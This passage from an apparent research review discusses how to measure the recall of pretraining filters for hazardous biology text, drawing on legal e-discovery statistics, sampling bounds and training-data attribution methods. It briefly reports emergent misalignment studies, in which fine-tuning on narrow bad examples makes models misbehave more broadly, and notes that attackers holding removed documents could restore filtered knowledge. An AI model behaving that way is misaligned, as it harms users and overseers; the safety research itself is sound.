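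Their conclusion that filtering caused no apparent net loss also applies to abilities outside biology. Filtering is more likely to damage knowledge closer to the target, in ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues' more aggressive filtering hurt these subjects most, though the loss was not significant at the 0.939 threshold.

### The value of discarded text

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether developers should discard even low-quality text. Most developers keep only a small part of the web pages they take from Common Crawl, a public archive. Mohri and colleagues applied five common quality filters to a sample of about 670 million tokens, and the filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, going through the text repeatedly.

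Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, predicted text best when trained on the unfiltered sample. Larger models even gained from extra pages with their words in random order.

Training on unfiltered text is better only when computing power is very plentiful relative to data. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that skipping the filter would start to help at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. They also expect a model to learn a false statement that appears often enough in its training data, though few documents in a brief check of Common Crawl contradicted correct answers.

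They studied filters that remove low-quality text, whereas hazard filters remove text because of its subject. Still, if large models can learn from shuffled pages, the science that hazard filters discard is probably useful for training too, and its value should rise as developers run short of new text. Hazard filters remove little text by volume. The strictest of O'Brien and colleagues' filters deleted less than a tenth of the documents, while the quality filters deleted between about half and 98% of the tokens.

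Dropping the quality filter would also give the hazard filter far more documents to screen. O'Brien and colleagues' corpus came from DCLM, a collection that keeps only one or two percent of the original crawl. At 1,220 tokens per document, the crawl's full 240 trillion tokens would be about 197 billion documents, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 197 million false alarms. The rate might also be higher, since the discarded pages differ from those the researchers used to test their filters.

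### A classifier's score is not an E-value

Multiplying the number of harmless documents by the false-positive rate gives an expected number of false alarms, which resembles BLAST's E-value. But BLAST has a theory of how often unrelated sequences reach a given score, including scores too rare to observe in any test, and no hazard filter appears to have come with a similar theory.

Biologists have extended E-values to new kinds of score before. Eddy (2008), in *A Probabilistic Model of Local Sequence Alignment That Simplifies Statistical Significance Estimation*, conjectured that chance scores from hidden Markov models follow a simple distribution, and supported this with simulations on 9,318 models. *Kappa-alpha plot derived structural alphabet and BLOSUM-like substitution matrix for rapid search* estimated λ and K by simulation for 3D-BLAST, which compares protein shapes, and then checked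 the E-values with shuffled queries.

Both cases relied on a supply of realistic random sequences. Shuffling the words of a web page doesn't produce a realistic harmless page, and a blocklist of single words would flag the shuffled page just as it flagged the original. More importantly, most of a filter's false alarms are real pages on neighbouring subjects, so they aren't chance matches in the biologist's sense.

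Of the methods Chen and colleagues tried, holdout loss comes closest to having a chance model. It compares the predictions of a specialised model with those of an ordinary one. If harmless documents were random output from the ordinary model, at most one in c of them would be at least c times as probable under the specialised model. A developer could then set c at 8.2 billion and expect no more than one false alarm in the example corpus.

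That assumption is far from true of real harmless documents. If the specialised model gave each token of a harmless virology paper a 5% higher probability, the ratio over 1,220 tokens would exceed 10²⁵. Chen and colleagues didn't present the score as a measure of significance.

Statisticians can also turn any score into a p-value, called a conformal p-value, by ranking a document against others that they know are harmless. This requires a representative set of harmless documents but no theory of how scores arise. However, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of documents in that set. O'Brien and colleagues' larger test set has 19,521 harmless documents, so even a document that outscored all of them would get a p-value of about 1 in 19,500. About 420,000 harmless documents in the example corpus could be expected to get a p-value that low.

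## Estimating how much a search has missed

To calculate a filter's recall, a developer needs to know how many hazardous documents the filter found and how many it missed. Experts can estimate the number found by reading a sample of the flagged documents. The missed ones are much harder to count because they are scattered among billions of harmless documents.

Lawyers have faced this problem for decades. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search its own files for relevant documents and hand them over, and the other side may ask how complete the search was. Researchers have therefore compared how much searchers think they have found with how much they actually found.

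### What searchers believe

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports on searches of about 40,000 documents for the defense of a company in a large lawsuit. Two defense lawyers made 51 requests for information. For each request, paralegals searched for words and combinations of words until the lawyer who made it stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. On the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, average recall was 20%.

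The lawyers had little reason to suspect this, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant. Blair and Maron blame the low recall on the need to guess which words the relevant documents would use. Writing a blocklist requires similar guesses, although O'Brien and colleagues' list of 6,178 terms is far longer than a paralegal's query.

Blair and Maron's recall figures are upper limits, because they sampled only the parts of the database where they expected to find missed documents and couldn't count any that were elsewhere. For most requests, under 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be impractically large.

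Software can misjudge its own recall too. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2010), in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, report a test at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search methods on shared collections. Each system ranked 685,592 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron and gave the probability that each was relevant to a topic. Adding up these probabilities gives the system's own estimate of its recall. These are some of the results for the 20,000 documents that each system ranked highest, averaged over eight topics:

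| Team | System's own estimate of recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox | 51.7% | 49.8% |
| Open Text | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| Democritus University of Thrace | 86.5% | 29.9% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 8.0% | 42.5% |

Of the 20 entries, 13 overestimated their recall and 7 underestimated it. Two other entries from the Thrace team had the same measured recall on every topic, but the team estimated their recall at 43.0% and 69.5%. A developer could likewise add up a hazard classifier's scores for the documents it kept, but the total would mean little unless the scores were accurate probabilities.

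*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a later test in which searchers did much better. Teams searched 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida for 34 topics. They learned whether each email was relevant as soon as they submitted it, and they had to declare when they had found as much as was reasonable. By that point, the organisers' automatic baseline had found 94.5% of the relevant emails, while two commercial teams using manual methods had found about 74%.

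One of those teams, e-Discovery Team (2017), disputed the labels and calculated its recall as 91.57% with its corrections and 75.46% without them. A team is likely to benefit from correcting the labels used to score it, but the organisers also found that recall depended heavily on the labeller. They had three other assessors judge 50 emails per topic. The baseline's recall fell to 88.3% when they used the majority vote, and to between 69.9% and 73.3% when they used any one assessor's labels. As with hazard labels, a good search's measured recall falls when it leaves out items that a labeller wrongly marked as relevant.

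The missed emails don't seem to have been unusual. Grossman and colleagues had assessors mark the most important emails and sort the relevant ones into 348 subtopics, and recall was about the same on both measures. This is less reassuring for hazard filters, because the searchers in this test were told correctly after every email whether it was relevant. One relevant email on an unfamiliar subtopic could lead them to others, whereas a filter that runs once can't use what it finds to improve the search.

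### Reading what the filter kept

Most published recall figures for hazard filters come from labelled test sets. These give a good estimate if the labelled documents resemble the hazardous documents in the corpus, which is hard to check. For example, the blocklist had already flagged every web page that O'Brien and colleagues labelled, so those pages couldn't be used to measure what the blocklist missed.

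The most direct alternative is to read a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. Lawyers call this an elusion test. Elusion is the share of relevant documents among those the search didn't find, which lawyers discard and developers keep. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document search, says elusion tests are joining or even replacing labelled test sets as the preferred check. It also warns that estimating recall from random samples takes more work when relevant documents are rarer.

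A search can have both low elusion and low recall. Suppose a search finds 5,000 relevant documents and discards 990,000 documents, 1% of which are relevant. Its elusion is only 1%, but it missed 9,900 relevant documents, so its recall is only 34%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read.

Some lawyers calculate recall from elusion with this formula:

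recall = 1 − (elusion × number of discarded documents / total number of relevant documents)

Dimm points out that both the elusion and the total are estimates from samples. For the same certainty, this method requires as much reading as estimating recall directly.

### The rule of three

Suppose experts read n random documents from those the filter kept and find nothing hazardous. If a share p of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance of this result is:

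(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance is 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three: if a random sample of n documents contains no hazardous ones, the true share is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if the true share were any higher, a sample of this size would have less than a 5% chance of containing no hazardous documents.

Finding nothing in 3 million documents therefore limits the hazardous share to about one in a million. In the example corpus of 8.2 billion documents, the filter could still have missed as many as 8,200 hazardous ones. If the corpus had only 8,200 to begin with, the filter's recall could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

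The empty sample is still some evidence that the filter works. If the filter caught nothing, a sample of this size would contain three hazardous documents on average and would be empty only 5% of the time. But a filter that caught half of the hazardous documents would still produce an empty sample 22% of the time.

Recall is at least 90% only if the filter missed no more than 820 hazardous documents, or one in 10 million. Showing this takes a sample of about 30 million documents with no hazardous ones in it. Even a filter with 95% recall would usually fail this test, because a sample that large would contain 1.5 hazardous documents on average.

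The amount of reading depends on how rare the target is:

| Share of the corpus that is hazardous | Documents to read, with none hazardous, to show 90% recall | Reading time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 9.5 years |

The times assume one person reading around the clock. The test would therefore take far too long for very rare targets, but it is quick for broad ones, like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. If their blocklist had a recall of 98%, it would have missed about 80,000 on-target documents by the earlier estimate, and a random sample of 10,000 kept documents would contain about 2 of them. If the recall were 80%, the sample would contain about 26.

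Reading 10,000 documents would take about 28 hours and would easily distinguish these two cases. O'Brien and colleagues would have learned much more about the blocklist's recall if they had labelled 75,000 documents it hadn't flagged instead of 75,000 it had.

### Mistakes by the readers

The rule of three assumes that readers recognise every hazardous document. If they recognise only half, the sample has to be twice as large to give the same upper bound. A language model could do the first reading, but if it misses the same kinds of documents as the filter, finding no hazardous documents in the sample is only weak evidence that the filter missed few.

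False alarms are also a problem. A reader who wrongly marks one harmless document in 100,000 as hazardous would mark about 300 in a sample of 30 million, but the test allows none. A second reader could check those 300 but wouldn't see the hazardous documents the first reader missed.

A developer who keeps drawing new samples until one is empty weakens the test. A filter with 90% recall has a 5% chance of producing an empty sample of 30 million documents on one attempt, but a 40% chance of producing one within ten attempts. Legal reviewers who stop once they think they have found enough face a related problem. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) say that most rules for deciding when to stop have no valid statistical guarantee, at least when a program learns from the review as it goes, and they provide sampling rules that have one.

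Lewis and colleagues also show that exceeding a recall target is a major source of unnecessary cost in legal review. Exceeding the target matters less to a developer who deletes flagged documents automatically, since wrongly deleting a few more does little harm.

### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers can reduce the reading by sampling more heavily where they expect to find missed documents. Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, use uneven sampling of this kind to estimate how many relevant documents remain. To correct for the unevenness, a standard estimator weights each find by the inverse of its chance of selection:

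estimated number of hazardous documents = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance that the sample includes document i, and the sum covers the hazardous documents in the sample. If the sample includes one in every 100 documents of some kind, each hazardous document of that kind in the sample counts as 100 hazardous documents.

Suppose a developer reads 10,000 of the million kept documents with the highest classifier scores and finds five hazardous ones, which gives an estimate of 500 for the whole million. The developer then reads 10,000 of the other 8.2 billion and finds none, but by the rule of three, that group could still contain about 2.5 million hazardous documents. Uneven sampling helps most if missed documents tend to have fairly high scores, but it helps little with hazardous text unlike the known examples, because the classifier may score such text no higher than ordinary web pages.

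The TREC test on the Enron documents had a mild version of this problem. For each topic, Cormack and colleagues sampled heavily from the documents that any system ranked highly and lightly from the rest. The lightly sampled group averaged about 604,000 documents, of which assessors read about 553, so each relevant document they found there counted as nearly 1,100 in the estimate. One topic had an estimated 2,544 relevant documents, with a 95% confidence interval of 479 to 4,608. On another topic, one system had a measured recall of 100.6%, which is possible only because recall was estimated from samples.

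### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and it also works with two searches of a corpus:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

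The recall of search A can be estimated by running a second search, B, and calculating the share of B's finds that A also found. This estimate is accurate if the searches make unrelated mistakes, but two searches often miss the same documents. The estimated recall is then too high, and more documents remain to be found than it implies.

Suppose the 8,200 hazardous documents in the example corpus consist of 5,000 in technical language and 3,200 in everyday language. Each search finds 90% of the technical documents but only 5% of the others. Within each group, the two searches make independent mistakes:

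| | Technical | Everyday | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 5,000 | 3,200 | 8,200 |
| Search A finds | 4,500 | 160 | 4,660 |
| Search B finds | 4,500 | 160 | 4,660 |
| Both find | 4,050 | 8 | 4,058 |

The estimated total is 4,660² / 4,058, or about 5,350, which is 2,850 too low. Search A appears to have a recall of 87% when its true recall is 57%. The two searches together find 5,262 documents, which appears to be 98% of the hazardous documents but is really 64%.

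But the method will overestimate the total if one search specialises in scientific papers and the other in forum posts, because the two will rarely find the same documents.

It fails completely on a filter like O'Brien and colleagues', which runs the classifier only on documents that the blocklist has flagged. The blocklist has already flagged everything the classifier finds, so the blocklist's estimated recall would be 100% no matter how many documents it missed.

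With several searches, statisticians can partly allow for some documents being harder to find than others. A common choice is Chao's estimator, which uses f₁, the number of documents that exactly one search found, and f₂, the number that exactly two found. It estimates that there are at least about f₁² / (2f₂) documents that no search found. The true number may be higher, so any recall calculated from this estimate is a maximum. If no search can recognise a certain kind of document, the overlaps between searches can't be used to estimate how many there are.

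### Planting known documents

A developer can also plant known examples in the corpus before running the filter and count how many it catches. Software testers similarly add errors to a program to see how many the reviewers find.

Planting known documents in the corpus avoids having to find rare ones. If the filter catches all of 30 planted documents, its recall on documents of that kind is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. At a prevalence of one in a million, the same assurance would require reading 30 million random documents. Planting also tests every step between the raw corpus and the final training data, including the software that extracts text from web pages or splits long documents into chunks. A separate test set may not reveal errors in those steps.

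But the result applies only to documents like the planted ones. Planting more of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no more representative. For example, good results on Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents didn't carry over to real training text.

A developer could plant lectures, forum posts and translations as well as papers, and report recall for each kind. To calculate recall for the whole corpus, the developer would also have to know what share of the real hazardous documents each kind made up. A filter that caught 99% of hazardous papers and 40% of hazardous forum posts would have an overall recall of 93% if nine-tenths of the hazardous documents were papers and the rest were forum posts, but only 46% if one-tenth were papers.

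### Biology's answer keys

Biologists can measure recall more directly because experts have already sorted collections of proteins into families. Brenner and colleagues could count every relative their programs missed, without sampling. The experts' classification was independent of the programs because it relied largely on protein shapes.

Hazardous text has no obvious independent check equivalent to protein shape, because experts, classifiers and language models all judge a document by reading the same words. Testing what a model can do after training on the filtered text comes closest, but it measures the combined effect of all the documents and doesn't identify the ones the search missed.

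Biology's answer keys also have gaps, because they contain only proteins that somebody has studied. Some, such as the Pfam families that Pearson and colleagues used, depend on methods similar to those under test. Protein families can at least stay much the same for years, whereas the line between hazardous and harmless text may move as models get better at combining facts.

Biologists can also publish their keys, which lets different laboratories test their programs on the same proteins. A complete key for weapons knowledge would be a guide to dangerous documents on the Internet, so developers can't publish one.

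### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues criticised companies including OpenAI for giving no precise details of their filtering. OpenAI mentioned its filtering in the model card (a document describing a model and its safety testing) for its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

Developers may have become more open since then, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 suggests that Beam's developer had no weapons-knowledge filter to evaluate.

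O'Brien and colleagues were far more open about their filter. They published the share of documents removed at each stage, the classifier's threshold, the blocklist's precision and recall on two test sets, and a random sample of 100 blocklist terms. They also released the trained models, so other researchers can test the models' knowledge. They say they could be relatively transparent because their subject was a proxy for dangerous knowledge and was not itself unsafe.

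Even so, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed, as a precaution. Anyone who had those documents could train a filtered model on what it had missed. They tried this with the 80,000 removed documents that their classifier had scored highest. Models trained on these documents learned less about the subject than models trained on the same number of tokens from the forget set. They expect that the gap would probably close for an attacker who had all the removed documents.

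Publishing a full blocklist for a truly dangerous subject would carry a similar risk, because it would show which terms experts consider important and could help people disguise hazardous text. Publishing detailed examples of what a filter missed would be worse, because they would point to dangerous documents still in the training data.

These reasons are much weaker for totals. A developer could report that experts had read 100,000 randomly chosen documents from the filtered corpus and found three hazardous ones, without identifying any of them. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Either concern may discourage a company from publishing even the amount of text it removed.

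An outside body could test filters without making the answer key public. TREC tested software this way in 2016, using 2.1 million emails from the offices of two former governors of Illinois. According to Grossman and colleagues, teams submitted their software in a sealed package, and the organisers ran it on computers without web access. The teams received only summary scores and never saw the emails.

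## Tracing a model's knowledge back to its documents

After training a model, a developer can look for missed documents by prompting the model for information it shouldn't have and searching for the text behind its answer. "The text behind its answer" can mean several things. Suppose a model generates the sentence "Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair." Some training documents may contain that exact sentence, and others may state the fact in different words. The documents that caused the output could include some of both, along with pages that never mention the Space Needle, such as a list of towers that other cities built for other fairs.

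Researchers often use "attribution" for three different methods. Exact-match search finds documents that share wording with a model's output, similarity search looks for documents with a similar meaning, and influence functions estimate which training documents caused the output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sources that support an answer from data that shaped the model, because evidence that a document does one doesn't show that it does the other.

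### Finding the same words

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so exact-match tools sort the corpus in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of "the Space Needle" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program only has to find where that stretch begins and ends, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. About 41 halvings narrow 1.4 trillion positions down to one.

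The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. One machine with 128 processors built an index that size in about two days. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, no matter how common the phrase was. The team indexed four public corpora with a combined 5 trillion tokens. Xu and colleagues later shrank the index to 0.44 times the size of the original text, but retrieving documents from it is slower. Their program takes up to 4.5 seconds to reconstruct 3,000 characters, compared with milliseconds for the older index.

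Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Their tool searches everything the largest of these models learned from, which is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
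2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, leaves up to 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

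The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average, but the results are often only loosely relevant. A human expert rated the relevance of results from an early version of the tool's settings on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The designers also warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. The list of documents is incomplete too, since the tool shows only ten documents for a phrase that appears in 5,000.

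Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on altered copies of code. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments of more than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Longer fragments contain more alterations, and each alteration breaks the match into short pieces that many unrelated files share.

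### Finding similar text

Embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers, offer a way around this problem because passages with similar meanings should get similar lists even if they share few words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe an embedding index for Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. They split 1.5 trillion tokens of training text into about 11 billion chunks, most of them a paragraph or two long, and used a small language model to turn each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers.

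Uncompressed, those lists would take up about 45 terabytes, and an exact search would have to compare the query with every one. The team therefore compressed each list from 4,096 bytes to 64 and sorted the lists into clusters. The whole index takes up 808 gigabytes. A search compares the query only with chunks in the nearest clusters (16 in the published test). The choice of clusters works much like a seed in BLAST, because the search skips chunks in all other clusters, however relevant they are.

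Madsen and colleagues tested the index by searching for 1,000 chunks that were already in it. The chunk itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is a useful check on the compression, but it hardly tests the clusters. The index stores each chunk in the nearest cluster, so a search for an identical chunk should always include the cluster that holds it. A paraphrase might fall into a different cluster, and measuring how often that happens would require a test with paraphrases.

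In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) ran a harder test of whether a search can find the source of an answer. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then trained nine existing models on the articles and asked those models questions about the articles' contents. Since the facts were invented, the researchers knew which article each answer should come from. To make the search harder, they added decoys that closely resembled an article but lacked the facts needed to answer the questions.

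A search succeeded if the right article, or a reworded version of it, was among the top ten results:

| Type of question | Best of 11 existing text searches | Search trained for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average over five types | 37.3% | 52.2% |

On average, the specially trained search, which could use the model's internal activity as well as text, beat the best existing search on every type of question. But it found the source of fewer than one in five answers to indirect questions, and it was tested on thousands of documents, whereas a pretraining corpus contains billions.

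### Estimating what caused an answer

A document can state a fact without being where the model learned it. Retraining the model without that document would show its effect, but repeating this for every document would take far too much compute for a large model. Influence functions instead estimate the effect using the already trained model.

The estimate relies on gradients. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, changed slightly. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, learning from the document should also make the answer more likely. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in this form:

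influence of document z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document.
- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the answer.
- H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes that the rest of the data would resist.

A positive result means that the model would predict the answer less well without the document.

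Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient for the answer is (2, 2). Document A has the gradient (1, 0), and document B has (0, 3). Without H, A's influence is 2 × 1 = 2 and B's is 2 × 3 = 6. If the loss has a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, including H leaves A's influence at 2 but reduces B's to 0.6, so A becomes more influential.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would contain 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers, so researchers use approximations:

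- **Gradient similarity** leaves out H and simply compares the gradients.
- **TrackStar** compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It also scales them all to the same length, so that a few documents with very large gradients don't dominate the results.
- **K-FAC** treats the layers of the model separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply a refined version, EK-FAC, to language models.
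- **MAGIC** avoids H altogether. It works backwards through the training run to calculate how a small change in the weight of each example would have affected the final model.

The formula itself assumes that training has reached a point of minimum loss, which is rarely true of language models. It can also undervalue documents with copies, as in the buried-chest example, because it estimates the effect of removing one document at a time. In experiments with invented facts, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting documents each made attribution less accurate.

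Researchers can test these estimates on small models by removing different parts of the training data, retraining each time and comparing the results with the predictions. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, did this with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. They measured how well each method ranked the effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance:

| Method | Agreement with retraining |
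|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE, a cheaper approximation to MAGIC | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

TrackStar did worst, but Quirke and colleagues say it scales best to large training sets. MAGIC was nearly perfect, but only on a short fine-tuning run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on the full training run of a model with 86 million parameters, about one-eightieth the size of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. Some of the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Even when the researchers limited that growth, agreement with retraining was only about 0.2. MAGIC worked well over stretches of 100 training steps, but the full run had more than 30,000.

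### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and applied it to the full training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, which held 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same passage length, an index of the 10-trillion-token example corpus would need about 5,400 terabytes.

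The researchers searched for passages behind 5,415 simple facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, an embedding method, in two ways. One was whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. The other was how much more likely the model became to give the right answer after one extra training step on a retrieved passage:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the right answer |
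|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about 2.5 times as much effect on the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect than those TrackStar chose.

Many of TrackStar's passages seem to have helped the model guess the answer. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which may have been enough to suggest Addis Ababa. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were wrong, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

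The extra training step probably favours TrackStar, because it changes the model according to a passage's gradient and TrackStar selects passages by their gradients. The step also measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may already have learned the fact, rather than its effect during training. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar selected more passages stating the fact as models got larger and trained for longer, so the difference may be smaller in today's much larger models.

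Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining instead. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences they had linked to certain facts. They looked at the 261 facts that only the first model had learned. It probably learned those facts because of the removed sentences, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

The methods mostly failed to find the relevant sentences. The researchers mixed the removed sentences with five million others and ranked them all by influence. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In K-FAC's results, 66% mentioned only one part. The best result for a model trained on a different corpus was 35%. Influence functions did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% in one case, so their accuracy depends heavily on what they are used to trace.

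The second Wikipedia model also kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. The published percentages imply that the first model knew roughly 660 of the facts tested and the second still knew roughly 400 of those. The second model may have guessed some of those answers from general patterns and learned others from sentences that the researchers' name matching missed.

Larger models show the same difficulty. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. The paper's main claim is that models learn to reason from text about procedures. If that also applies to dangerous tasks, models may learn them partly from text about harmless work with similar steps,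 like the course on gears and springs in the watch-repair example.

### What tracing could add to filtering

Chang and colleagues found that many of the most influential passages didn't state the fact at all, and a topic classifier would probably miss such text. This makes it more plausible that highly influential tokens could pass Rathi and Radford's classifier unnoticed, a possibility they raise themselves. They suggest filtering by influence as future work.

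But deleting an influential document doesn't necessarily help. If thousands of sentences about Paris each make a model slightly better at answering a question about France, deleting ten of them will change very little, and deleting all of them will damage much of what the model knows about geography. According to Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they tried to make a model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by a third, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting about 2% of the tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

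Influence has also done well in experiments on fine-tuning, where the training sets are much smaller. Quirke and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly more generally. They report that filtering by influence reduced it about as well as a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes better. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ran a similar comparison and found that half of the test questions were enough to choose examples that affected behaviour on all of them. *Concept Influence* (2026) measured each example's effect on a model's internal representation of a trait, such as being evil, and found relevant examples more reliably than standard influence functions. These experiments were about removing bad behaviour, though, and removing knowledge may be harder.

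At least one published test used a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Quirke and colleagues took one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP forget set. They used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to the model's performance on the biology questions, then retrained the model without the top 10%. Its loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed the same number of tokens at random.

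This is good evidence that influence scores can identify text that matters for a hazardous subject, but much weaker evidence that they could find such text in a pretraining corpus. Most of the training text was already on the subject, so the method didn't have to pick out a few relevant documents from billions of irrelevant ones. The experiment also compared influence with random deletion, not with a topic classifier, which might have found many of the same tokens. No published test appears to have traced hazardous knowledge, or a proxy for it, through a full pretraining corpus and counted how many relevant documents the search missed.

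Tracing also normally requires a model that has already learned the knowledge. Quirke and colleagues had to teach their filtered model the subject before they could trace it. A developer could instead trace the knowledge in an older or smaller model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that such substitutes work reasonably well if they share the target model's general architecture. Even untrained models gave somewhat informative scores, which suggests that influence methods could be somewhat useful before training begins.

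Lee and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They scored how much the same blocks of text mattered in separate training runs, which differed only in details such as the random starting point or the number of examples per step. The scores from different runs were almost unrelated, with a correlation never above 0.09. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' findings, though the two teams used different methods and tasks. If Lee and colleagues' results also hold for large models, a list of influential documents from one model would be a poor guide to what the developer should remove before training the next.

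Broader patterns did carry over between runs. Lee and colleagues taught models to do arithmetic and found that worked examples consistently had a large effect, both helpful and harmful. When they removed all the worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Tracing may therefore be more useful for finding what kinds of text a filter should look for than for identifying individual documents.

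It would still be hard to know how much a trace had missed. Chang and colleagues, and Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, both report "recall@10", which counts a search as successful if at least one correct document is in the top ten. For filtering, the recall that matters is the share of all correct documents that the search finds. If 200 documents state a fact, a search that finds one of them in its top ten scores 100% on recall@10 while missing the other 199. Even if all ten results were correct, the search would have found only 5% of the documents.

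Results from small tests may not hold up in large collections either. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older influence method, using a score that would be 1 if a correct sentence always came first. TRAK's score fell from 0.401 when it chose from about 300 sentences for each fact to 0.001 when it chose from 19.6 million.

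## How much missed documents teach a model

A missed document does harm only if the model learns something from it. A filter with modest recall may therefore be good enough if the model learns little from the documents that remain. Even excellent recall can be insufficient if a single remaining document contains everything an attacker needs. To measure how much a model learns from missed documents, researchers have to train models on the filtered text and test them. This is expensive because each version of a filter needs its own pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues used a computing contract worth $476,000 for their runs.

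### What the filtered models still knew

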